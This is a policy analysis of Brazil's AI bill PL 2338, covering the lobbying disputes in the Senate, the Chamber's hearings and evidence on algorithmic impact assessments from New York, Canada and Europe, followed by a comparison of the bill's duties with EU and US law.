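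Individual workers would still have some protection despite the cuts. Dismissal decisions are on the high-risk list, and the bill lets anyone affected by a high-risk system ask for human review. A cashier dismissed on an algorithm's advice could use that right. But it would do little for 300 cashiers whom a supermarket replaced with self-service tills, because a reviewer might find nothing wrong with any single decision. The rules on mass dismissals were meant for such cases, but the Senate text replaces them with guidelines.

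The committee was due to vote on 3 December, but both opposition and government senators questioned parts of the draft. Gomes gave them 48 hours to respond, according to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação da inteligência*.

Groups outside the Senate made their final appeals the same day. Data Privacy Brasil supported the draft of 28 November in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), though it regretted the cuts affecting workers. It pointed out that Brazil's Constitution promises workers protection from automation and warned about pressure from powerful industries. It probably feared that holding out for a better text would produce a worse one. Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024), a letter from business groups to the committee about copyright,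 argued that Brazil's competitiveness in AI was at stake.

The table shows how the main disputes ended.

| Issue | What the Senate approved | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Optional for most systems | Industry |
| Algorithmic impact assessment | Compulsory for high-risk systems, but with less detail than in 2023 | Rights groups kept the duty; industry got a lighter version |
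| High-risk list | Regulators can add new uses | Rights groups |
| Social media algorithms | Removed from the high-risk list | Platforms and the opposition |
| Live facial recognition | Banned in public places, with four exceptions | Police |
| Workers | Guidelines and training remain, but most other protections are gone | Industry |
| Simplified rules | Available to more kinds of projects | Industry and the economic ministries |
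| Copyright | Developers must pay for works used in training | Publishers, musicians and news organisations |

Rights groups kept the bill's structure, but industry got many of its duties lightened. Both kept lobbying once the bill reached the Chamber, industry because it had already won concessions, and rights groups because restoring a few words, such as "must" instead of "may", would make a large difference.

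### Who spoke at the Chamber's hearings in 2025

The Chamber's special committee heard outside speakers at eleven public hearings between June and September 2025. Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) recorded each speaker's sector in *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*. They work at Data Privacy Brasil, which lobbies on the bill, but they present the study as separate from the organization's official position.

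| Date | Subject | Private sector | Government | Civil society | Academia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Concepts and models of regulation | 33% | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| 17 June | Concepts and models of regulation | 43% | 29% | 29% | 0% |
| 8 July | Fundamental rights | 29% | 14% | 29% | 29% |
| 6 August | Governance | 29% | 57% | 14% | 0% |
| 12 August | Competitiveness | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
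| 19 August | Infrastructure, funding and sandboxes | 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 26 August | Infrastructure, funding and sandboxes | 33% | 17% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 September | Generative AI and copyright | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 9 September | Generative AI and copyright | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 16 September | Public services and critical infrastructure | 13% | 50% | 13% | 25% |
| 30 September | Public services and critical infrastructure | 29% | 43% | 0% | 29% |
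| **Average** | | **33.1%** | **27.7%** | **21.6%** | **17.6%** |

The averages weight every hearing equally, regardless of how many people spoke. Rodrigues and her colleagues report an average of 15% for academia, but their figures for the individual hearings average 17.6%. Using 17.6% brings the total to 100%.

Civil society's 21.6% share overstates how much deputies heard about the rights of people affected by AI. More than half of it comes from the two hearings on copyright, where the main question was whether AI companies should pay creators. Without them, civil society's average share falls to 13% and the private sector's rises to 36%. Rodrigues and colleagues also did not check whether every group that appeared as civil society was independent of business.

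No one from civil society spoke at either hearing on regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. These trials can involve real customers or patients, so deputies would have benefited from hearing someone represent those groups.

Many of the arguments repeated those in the Senate. Speakers disagreed about whether Brazil needs a new regulator or should strengthen the ANPD and Anatel, the telecommunications regulator. Some wanted national data centres to reduce Brazil's dependence on foreign companies, and others worried that the centres would damage the environment. On copyright, cultural groups wanted payment when a company trains a model on their work. Technology companies mostly preferred to let creators opt out electronically, or to pay when a product makes commercial use of the work.

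Several newer proposals would change how companies test AI. One would allow AI in healthcare only after formal proof that it works for patients, and would then require continuous monitoring. This is much stricter than PL 2338, which requires developers of high-risk systems to test their safety but not to prove any medical benefit. A scan-reading tool, for example, might be safe but not help doctors find more tumours. A related proposal would create digital bioethics committees, modelled on those that review medical research in Brazil, to examine the risks and benefits independently.

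Business speakers proposed a safe harbour, under which regulators would presume that a company following international technical standards complies with the law. This would give companies certainty and save regulators work, but it would protect the public only as well as the standards did. Another proposal was a seal of conformity, mainly for small and medium-sized companies, which could help them win customers who had never heard of them.

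Some speakers wanted separate rules for foundation models, the general models on which companies build many products, and for the finished products. They compared the model to an engine and the product to a car. Both need testing, because an engine can pass every test on a workbench and still end up in a car with bad brakes. A developer should test a model for dangerous abilities before selling it, and a hospital that builds a product on the model should test how the product affects patients.

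Rodrigues and her colleagues conclude that regulation and innovation reinforce each other, but their evidence is a record of what people said at hearings, which can't show whether this is true. In October 2025, the committee moved on to regional seminars, which its chair, Luísa Canziani, wanted to use to show successful uses of AI in Brazil. Deputies might have learned more about which risks to regulate from failed projects.

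### Disagreements about values and facts

Some of these disputes would continue even if everyone agreed on the facts. If police cameras recognised every face correctly, the Coalizão's argument about false matches would no longer apply. Many people would still not want the state to know where they go, while others would gladly accept it to catch murderers. Research on the cameras' error rate can't settle how much privacy people should give up.

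The copyright dispute is also partly about fairness. Economists can estimate how much payments would cost AI companies, but people would still have to judge whether a songwriter deserves money when a model learns from her songs. People also disagree about who should carry the risk while the evidence is uncertain. The precautionary principle supports acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. Pontes objects to including it in the bill because he thinks it was borrowed from environmental law and doesn't suit AI. Rights groups would rather have a company delay a product than expose the public to it before knowing whether it is harmful.

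Other disputes depend on facts that researchers can investigate. The most important is whether impact assessments change what companies do. The rights groups have a strong case for compulsory assessments if companies use them to find and fix faults, but CNI is right that the duty mostly adds costs if companies fill in the forms and launch the same product anyway. Another such fact is how much the assessments would cost a small company.

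Another question is whether PL 2338 would set Brazil apart from its trading partners. Industry's warning about lost investment is much more convincing if Brazil would demand far more than other large markets do. Senado Notícias reported that the American and Chinese presidents ruled out AI regulation at their meeting in September 2026, which may make Brazilian companies more nervous about new duties. But a Brazilian company that sells AI in Europe will have to meet European rules whatever Brazil's Congress decides.

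It is also unclear whether Brazil has enough regulators, testers and skilled workers. Binding duties would require them to tell a serious assessment from a superficial one. CNI's approach would require them too, spread across many agencies instead of concentrated in one. Ribeiro's living law may require them most, because someone has to notice when the rules are out of date.

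## Whether impact assessments change what companies do

No company has yet had to do an algorithmic impact assessment under PL 2338, so the evidence on whether the duty would work comes from similar duties elsewhere. The closest are New York City's law on hiring tools, Canada's rules for federal agencies, and the data protection assessments required of companies in Europe.

An assessment can reduce harm by making a company look for a fault it would otherwise miss, as the makers of the CV-ranking tool did when they found that it marked women down for career breaks. It can also give a regulator evidence to check, or give the people affected information they can act on. But a company that fears what it might find can test for the wrong faults. A regulator may never read the assessment, or may lack the skill to spot its flaws. A job applicant may never find it, or may need the job too badly to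 apply elsewhere.

| Duty | Who assesses | Who sees the result | What breaking the rule can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring tools | An independent auditor whom the employer hires | The public sees a summary on the employer's website | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |
| Canada, federal agencies | The agency itself, with outside review of riskier systems | The public, through a government website | Internal government measures, not fines |
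| EU, personal data | The company or public body that controls the data | The regulator, in some cases; publication is optional | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide revenue |
| PL 2338, high-risk AI | The developer and the deployer, each for its own role | The regulator sees the developer's; the public sees the conclusions | Up to R$50 million or 2% of revenue in Brazil, or suspension of the system |

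In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared 16 frameworks for assessing AI risks, including Canada's, and wrote that it was unclear how effective the frameworks were. There is more evidence now, but most of it is about whether organisations do the assessments, with very little on whether the assessments benefit anyone.

### How many New York employers published an audit

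New York's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an auditor compare how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and races. The employer must also publish a summary every year and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to fix anything.

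In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked how many employers had published audit reports or notices to applicants. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers verified the students' findings and emailed the employers, ending up with 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

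The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether this describes its hiring, so two companies could use identical software and only one of them would owe an audit. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or has no such tool. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample also leaned towards companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures might differ for shops and warehouses.

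Some employers seem to have interpreted the exemption too broadly. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) reports that Ben Fichter, whose firm audits hiring tools, told the Wall Street Journal that many employers considered themselves exempt because their tools didn't entirely replace human decisions. But the law also covers tools that "substantially assist" those decisions.

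Several auditors told researchers that other employers had paid for a bias audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below the 0.8 threshold in the US guidelines. Withholding the results can cost less than publishing them, because a single violation, at $1,500 a day, costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants or the federal government win a much larger case.

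The most visible change was that some employers stopped using the tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that employers were doing so even without enforcement, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It's hard to say whether applicants benefited, because a recruiter reading CVs by hand may be just as biased, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure that bias.

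### What the published audits missed

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Collecting them took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central collection. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

This finding is compatible with the earlier study, even though only nine of that study's 386 ratios were below 0.8. The earlier study counted individual ratios, while this finding counts audits, each of which contains many ratios because it splits applicants by sex, by race and by both together. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 30 independent ratios would have about an even chance of containing at least one such ratio.

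The more serious problem is missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. That group's true selection rate must then lie between these limits:

selected ÷ (applied + unknown) and (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

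The corrected CV-ranking tool shortlisted 57 of 240 women and 43 of 160 men, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.88. If another 40 people had applied without giving their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would fall to 57/280 and the ratio to 0.76. If the tool shortlisted all 40 women instead, the ratio would rise to 1.29. In the worst case, missing data on only 9% of applicants makes the result almost uninformative.

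Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits that gave the number of unknown applicants could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Auditors also calculated the same ratio in different ways. It should never exceed 1, because the denominator is always the selection rate of the most selected group, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, mainly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules also leave larger questions to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Since auditors disagreed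 on a calculation that the rules define, companies that devise their own methods under PL 2338 will probably disagree much more.

A few audits had little chance of finding a fault. The law allows made-up "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit could not show whether the hiring tool was biased against women.

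Even a careful audit of this type can miss what a direct test would find. For tools that give scores, the city's method counts how many people in each group score above the median, but an employer with 400 applicants and ten vacancies cares only about the top of the ranking. A tool could put equal numbers of men and women in the upper half and still fill the top 20 places with men. A tester could find this by checking the top 20, or could submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the scores. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring gaps at every point in the score distribution.

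### When a regulator checked the audits

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in 32 employers' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

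The Comptroller gave mostly mundane reasons for this very large disagreement over the same 32 audits. The department had a workbook for such reviews but didn't use it, and it didn't ask the city's technology office for help, though it could have. The law's other safeguard, complaints from the public, worked no better, since 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

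Brazil would avoid some of New York's problems. An employer couldn't escape PL 2338 by saying that a human makes the final hiring decision, and the ANPD's public database would spare researchers the hundreds of hours they spent searching for audits in New York.

Companies in Brazil would also have an incentive to hide bad results, but a weaker one. In New York, an employer with no audit has no results that a rejected applicant can use against it. In Brazil, a company without test results could struggle in court if the judge reversed the burden of proof. The possible fines in Brazil are also far larger. But New York requires an independent auditor and specifies which numbers to publish, and PL 2338 does neither.

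### Canada's compulsory assessments

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied since April 2019. It requires federal agencies to complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a visa.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is far more specific than anything in PL 2338. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four impact levels, which determine the agency's duties. From level 2 upwards, the agency needs a peer review. At levels 3 and 4, a human must make the final decision, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes.

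A fixed score makes assessments easier to compare, but it also gives agencies a target. If an agency earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, the tool takes 15% off its risk score. Without the deduction, a system that scores 58% of the maximum for risk is level 3, which starts just above 50%. With it, the score falls to 49.3%, which is level 2, and a human no longer has to make the final decision. The deduction is fair if the safeguards are real, but the agency answers the questions itself. The researcher Fenwick McKelvey warned early on that the score left room for interpretation, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*.

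Canadian federal agencies were slow to publish their impact assessments. Research Money reported that the only one at first came from the Treasury Board, which wrote the directive. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported that the public register had 18 by April 2024, although researchers had counted hundreds of federal uses of AI. The World Privacy Forum (2024) found 22 by August. That is about four a year for the whole federal government. The number has probably grown since, because agencies had until June 2026 to bring older systems into compliance (*SCITUS*, 2026).

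As in New York, nobody can turn these counts into a rate of compliance. The government told CTV News that the duty applies where AI can have significant impacts, such as helping to make administrative decisions, and many uses of AI have no such impacts. In November 2025 Canada published its first register of all federal AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that 86% of the register's 409 systems were for internal use. An internal program that transcribes meetings, for example, probably needs no assessment. Still, the law professor Teresa Scassa suggested in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that only some of the assessments meant to be on the government's open data site are there.

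There is less evidence on the quality of the assessments. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* identified gaps in peer review, the timing of publication, and the questionnaire's treatment of model bias. Amendments in 2023 required agencies to publish the assessment and the peer review findings before launch. Officials told the World Privacy Forum that early assessments, which IT departments often wrote alone, improved once lawyers and subject specialists joined in. *AI Governance on the Ground* gives the immigration department as the main example. The claim is plausible, but these officials run the scheme, and nobody seems to have checked their impression by scoring the assessments.

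Canada has one good example of an assessment informing the people affected. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, uses the immigration department's published assessments as his main public source on the systems that process his clients' applications. Visa applicants are unlikely to read a questionnaire with more than a hundred questions, but their lawyers might. New York's law instead depends on job seekers finding an audit, understanding it and applying elsewhere.

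Canada's experience is most relevant to Brazilian public bodies, which would also assess themselves and publish some of the results. It is a poor guide to how private companies would behave. Canadian federal agencies were slow to publish even though they had little to lose, since they don't compete for customers or worry about rivals copying their software. Companies have more to lose by publishing, but unlike the agencies, they could be fined.

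### Data protection assessments in Europe and Brazil

European companies have done many more impact assessments. Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required one before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. But the GDPR doesn't require companies to publish these assessments, and published ones are hard to find. When companies do publish one, it is usually only the final document, so readers can't tell whether the company changed anything while writing it.

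Two well-known cases suggest when impact assessments have an effect. In 2018 the Dutch justice ministry published an assessment of Microsoft Office, which the Dutch government used on about 300,000 computers. It found that the software was sending Microsoft data about how individuals used it, and that Microsoft had not publicly documented this. Microsoft then changed the software and its contract with the government. A new assessment in 2019 found that Microsoft had dealt with the high risks in the main desktop version, but not in the web and mobile versions.

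The other case is from Britain, which kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU. In October 2023 the data protection regulator warned Snap in a preliminary notice that it might not have properly assessed the risks of its chatbot, My AI, especially to children. Snap did a more thorough assessment, and in May 2024 the regulator said it was satisfied and closed the case. This is decent evidence that a regulator can force a company to do a better assessment, but weaker evidence that children became safer, because the regulator was judging the assessment.

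In both cases, someone with power over the company read the assessment. The Dutch government could have switched suppliers, and the British regulator could have ordered Snap to stop offering the chatbot. A Brazilian supermarket has no such power over the maker of its hiring software, but Brazil's federal government might, since it is a large customer. Both cases are also famous because the assessments worked. Thousands of others may have changed nothing, or may have led companies to fix faults before anyone outside knew.

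Brazil's own data protection reports are hard to study for the same reason. Brazilian researchers have, however, designed a set of assessment surveys for the country, whose recommendations depend on the system's level of impact. *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (Corrêa, Santos and colleagues, 2024) presents the surveys and criticises several older tools for leaving developers to judge their own success. PL 2338 does the same until regulators write detailed rules. Regulators could use the surveys as a template, but a proposed method isn't evidence that companies would act on the results.

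*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, also offers a little experimental evidence on whether filling in a form makes people think harder. In it, 38 university students played roles such as product manager and completed one of three real forms, including Canada's, for an imagined AI product. The exercise seemed to influence how they saw the product's risks, though they doubted how well the forms could help people foresee harm. The students did not face the financial pressures of a real launch, such as losing a bonus over a delay.

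### Whether better enforcement would fix the problem

People who favour compulsory assessments can reply that New York's experience shows only that a badly drafted law with almost no enforcement doesn't work. That reply is convincing about the number of audits, because employers chose whether the law applied to them and had little reason to expect a fine if they ignored it.

The reply is less convincing about the quality of the audits. Inspectors could have made more employers publish, but they couldn't have supplied the race and sex of applicants who preferred not to give them. Heavier fines wouldn't have stopped auditors from choosing different comparison groups either, because the rules were unclear enough for each auditor to think it was right. Both faults need better rules, though these would only partly solve the problem of missing data. For example, a rule could require companies to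 publish, beside each ratio, the full range of values it could take given the missing data.

Canada is harder for defenders of impact assessments to explain. Its directive sets out a detailed method and is mandatory for the agencies it covers, yet publication was still slow. Defenders may be right to blame the lack of fines, but if they attribute every disappointing result to weak enforcement, no result could count against assessments. To support their argument, they need a case in which strong enforcement led to less harm. The Snap case comes closest, but even there the public learned more about the paperwork than about the effects on children.

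Sceptics also lack evidence about outcomes. No study of New York's law has shown that it failed to reduce discrimination, and Wright and colleagues say the available data can't show whether discrimination rose or fell. CNI's fear that companies will fill in the forms and launch the same product anyway is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it so far. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a duty to assess does little by itself when the company can decide that it doesn't apply and nobody competent reads the result.

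### Which design features went with better results

No country has tried the same assessment with and without a particular feature, so the case for each feature rests on a few examples and common sense. The best supported feature is a reader with the power to act on the result, as in the Dutch and British cases. The Comptroller's review adds that such a reader needs a procedure and has to follow it, since having a workbook and experts nearby was not enough for New York's department.

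A central public collection also seems worth having. Canada's made its assessments useful to a lawyer. New York has none, so employers could overwrite last year's audit with this year's at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the regulator before they use a tool, and to keep old versions online. Registration would also help with null compliance, because an employer using an unregistered tool would plainly be in breach, although somebody would still have to discover the tool.

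The bill's optional preliminary assessment is also weakest at identifying which AI systems are in use. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (September 2026) reported that the Comptroller had criticised New York City's own use of AI, partly because risk assessments were voluntary and the city relied on its agencies to report which systems they had. If a city government can't keep track of its own systems this way, a Brazilian regulator will find it harder to keep track of those used by thousands of private companies.

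There is less evidence for involving the people affected. San José, California, tested cameras that could detect potholes, but also tents and vehicles in which homeless people might be living. An engineer measuring how accurately the cameras detect tents might never ask whether the city should be looking for them. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes an assessment process meant to let community groups respond to the trial and influence its scope.

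Regulators could add most of these features without going back to Congress, because the bill lets them set the procedure for assessments. They could specify which figures a company must report, require it to state how much data is missing, and define "conclusions" so that the public sees the numbers. A requirement that deployers file their assessments, as developers must, would be easier to defend in court if the Chamber wrote it into the law.

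## How the duties compare with EU and US law

Whether PL 2338 would drive investment away depends partly on what companies already have to do elsewhere. As of December 2026, the EU and US require less of them than participants in the Brazilian debate tend to assume. The European Union has postponed its main duties on high-risk AI until December 2027. The United States has no general federal law on AI, and its most demanding new state laws cover only a few very large developers.

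The table sets the Senate text beside the EU AI Act, with its amendments of July 2026, and US law.

| | PL 2338 | EU AI Act | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | No | Bans and rules on general-purpose models, but not the duties for high-risk systems | California's frontier law; New York's and Illinois's start in January 2027 |
| What triggers a duty | A listed high-risk use, or a developer's finding of systemic risk | A listed use, a safety role in a regulated product, or a model's capabilities | For frontier models, computing power and revenue; for decisions such as hiring, it depends on the state |
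| Who classifies | The company, if it chooses to; regulators can overrule it | The company, which must record and register any claim to an exemption; the Commission can designate models | The company, by applying the thresholds in the law |
| What companies must test | Safety and, for deployers, reliability, with no set method | Performance against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance; for the most capable models, systemic risks | Catastrophic risks, by methods that frontier developers choose and publish |
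| Who checks | Mostly the company; regulators can audit | Mostly the company; outside bodies for some biometric systems and products | Mostly the company; outside auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
| What the public sees | Conclusions of the impact assessment, minus trade secrets | An entry in an EU database; for models, a summary of the training data | Frontier developers' safety frameworks and reports on new models |
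| Maximum fine | R$50 million or 2% of revenue in Brazil | €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue for banned uses; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches | $1 million per violation in California; $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| Rights of affected people | Explanation, challenge and human review for high-risk systems | Notice and explanation for high-risk decisions; human review of fully automated ones | No general federal right; some state rights |

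### What counts as high risk in Europe

Article 6 of the EU's AI Act sets out two ways an AI system can become high risk. One is through product safety law. An AI system is high risk if it performs a safety function in a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that EU law already requires an outside body to check. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the article's current wording.

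The other way is through Annex III, a list that covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, work, essential services, policing, migration and justice. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives CV-sorting software as an example.

PL 2338 has a list of high-risk uses similar to the EU's, but it does not also classify systems as high risk through product law. It puts medical diagnosis and self-driving vehicles on the same list as recruitment. The Senate left credit scoring off the list, although the EU treats it as high risk. The EU bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but Brazil's bill would allow it as a high-risk use.

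A system on the European list can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm. It must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare material for someone else's assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone doesn't exempt a system, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. An employer therefore couldn't claim the exemption just because a recruiter makes the final choice.

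Under the European rule, a company that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before launch, register the system and show the document to any authority that asks. The Chamber could be interested in this approach because it falls between the Senate's version, which made the preliminary assessment optional for almost everyone, and the position of CGI.br, which wants it to be compulsory for everyone. The maker of a hiring tool who thinks it is harmless has to explain why, but the maker of a film recommender does not have to write anything. A similar rule in Brazil would cover most of the doubtful cases and create very little work for everyone else.

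The weakness is that the company still decides how risky its own system is. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) warns of "risk hacking", in which companies measure risk in whatever way keeps their system out of the high-risk category. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, but there is no official method for calculating it.

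Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 2% of suitable applicants, and a suitable job seeker applies to 50 employers that all use it. If the errors are independent, her chance of at least one wrongful rejection is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the tool instead makes the same mistake about the same person every time, 2% of suitable job seekers are rejected by all 50 employers, which is probably worse. The tool's maker could accurately report a risk of 2% in both cases. Brazilian regulators would face the same problem, since article 15 of the bill also requires them to weigh likelihood and severity but provides no method for doing so.

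### How European developers must test

The European testing duty is much more specific than Brazil's. Under article 9 of the EU AI Act, a developer has to test a high-risk system before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has defined beforehand. It also has to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. PL 2338 has neither requirement.

The maker of the CV-ranking tool might decide in advance that the tool must select women at no less than 0.8 times the rate of men. The tool would pass, because the ratio in its final test was 0.88, but the 95% range around that figure started at 0.63. A more cautious company would require the whole range to lie above 0.8. With the same selection rates, it would need about 4,700 applications to show this, instead of 400. The Act lets the developer choose either rule, as long as the threshold suits the system's purpose. Its advantage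 over the Brazilian bill is that the company has to choose before it knows the result, so it can't pick a test that its product has already passed.

Developers must also examine their data for bias and make sure it represents the people on whom customers will use the system. Europe, like Brazil, treats data about people's race as sensitive. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets deployers as well as developers use such data to find and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, such as synthetic data, won't work. They must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Gomes's draft gives Brazilian companies no comparable permission, and adding one would remove a good excuse for not testing.

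### Who checks the tests in Europe

Before selling a high-risk system, a European developer must complete a conformity assessment, the formal check that the product meets the Act's requirements. For nearly everything on the Annex III list, including recruitment, the developer does the whole assessment itself.

Biometric systems are the exception, because their developers need a notified body, a testing organisation that a member state has approved, unless they have fully applied official technical standards. Regulated products such as medical devices follow the procedures in their own laws, which often involve an outside body. The Commission can extend outside checks to the rest of the list, but it must consider whether enough notified bodies exist to do the work.

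The technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into instructions that an engineer can follow. Harmonised standards are written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request and officially listed by the EU. If a company follows one, authorities must presume that the company meets the corresponding requirement. This "presumption of conformity" resembles the safe harbour that business speakers proposed to the Chamber in 2025.

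Europe's delays show the risk of basing a Brazilian safe harbour on EU technical standards, since almost none would have been available. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

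### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The nearest European equivalent to Brazil's algorithmic impact assessment is the fundamental rights impact assessment in article 27 of the EU AI Act. Only certain deployers have to do one: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A supermarket that uses an AI hiring tool doesn't have to do one, although it may need a data protection assessment under the GDPR.

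The deployer has to describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, how the system could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs. It then sends the results to the authority on a standard questionnaire, which the EU's AI Office has to design. The deployer can reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases.

PL 2338 requires more parties to carry out impact assessments than EU law does, because it covers developers and deployers of every high-risk system. It also requires the conclusions to be published. But EU law gives developers separate duties on testing, data and documentation, which cover much of what Brazil would put into the impact assessment. Comparing only the impact assessments would therefore make Brazil look stricter than it is.

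### General-purpose models in Europe

EU law, unlike Brazil's bill, uses a numerical threshold to decide which models deserve the most attention. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common way to estimate this total is to multiply the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

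The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. These rules prevent a developer from avoiding most duties by finding no systemic risk in its own product, as PL 2338 allows.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Brazilian Senate removed the duty to mitigate from its bill in December 2024.

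A voluntary EU code of practice from July 2025 explains the duties in more detail. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to testing for four risks: cyber attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators in many cases. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Meta refused. Signing doesn't give a developer the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026.

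### Which European rules apply in December 2026

The EU's bans on the most dangerous uses have applied since February 2025. The duties on general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. A ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. Generative systems already on sale in August 2026 had to start marking their output by the same date.

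The EU's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU attributed the postponement to missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities, and acknowledged that the burden on companies was heavier than expected.

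Under the amended Act, a company that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before December 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, and its maker would have a reason not to improve it much.

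*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and gave the EU more time. Raposo thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and a delay doesn't change those requirements. CNI could use her argument in Brazil. Supporters of PL 2338 could reply that the EU kept nearly all the duties after a serious attempt to simplify them. Both arguments are fair, but the official reasons for the delay matter more for Brazil, whose bill leaves even more of the detail to regulators. If Brazil's duties started before regulators had written that detail, companies would have the same complaint.

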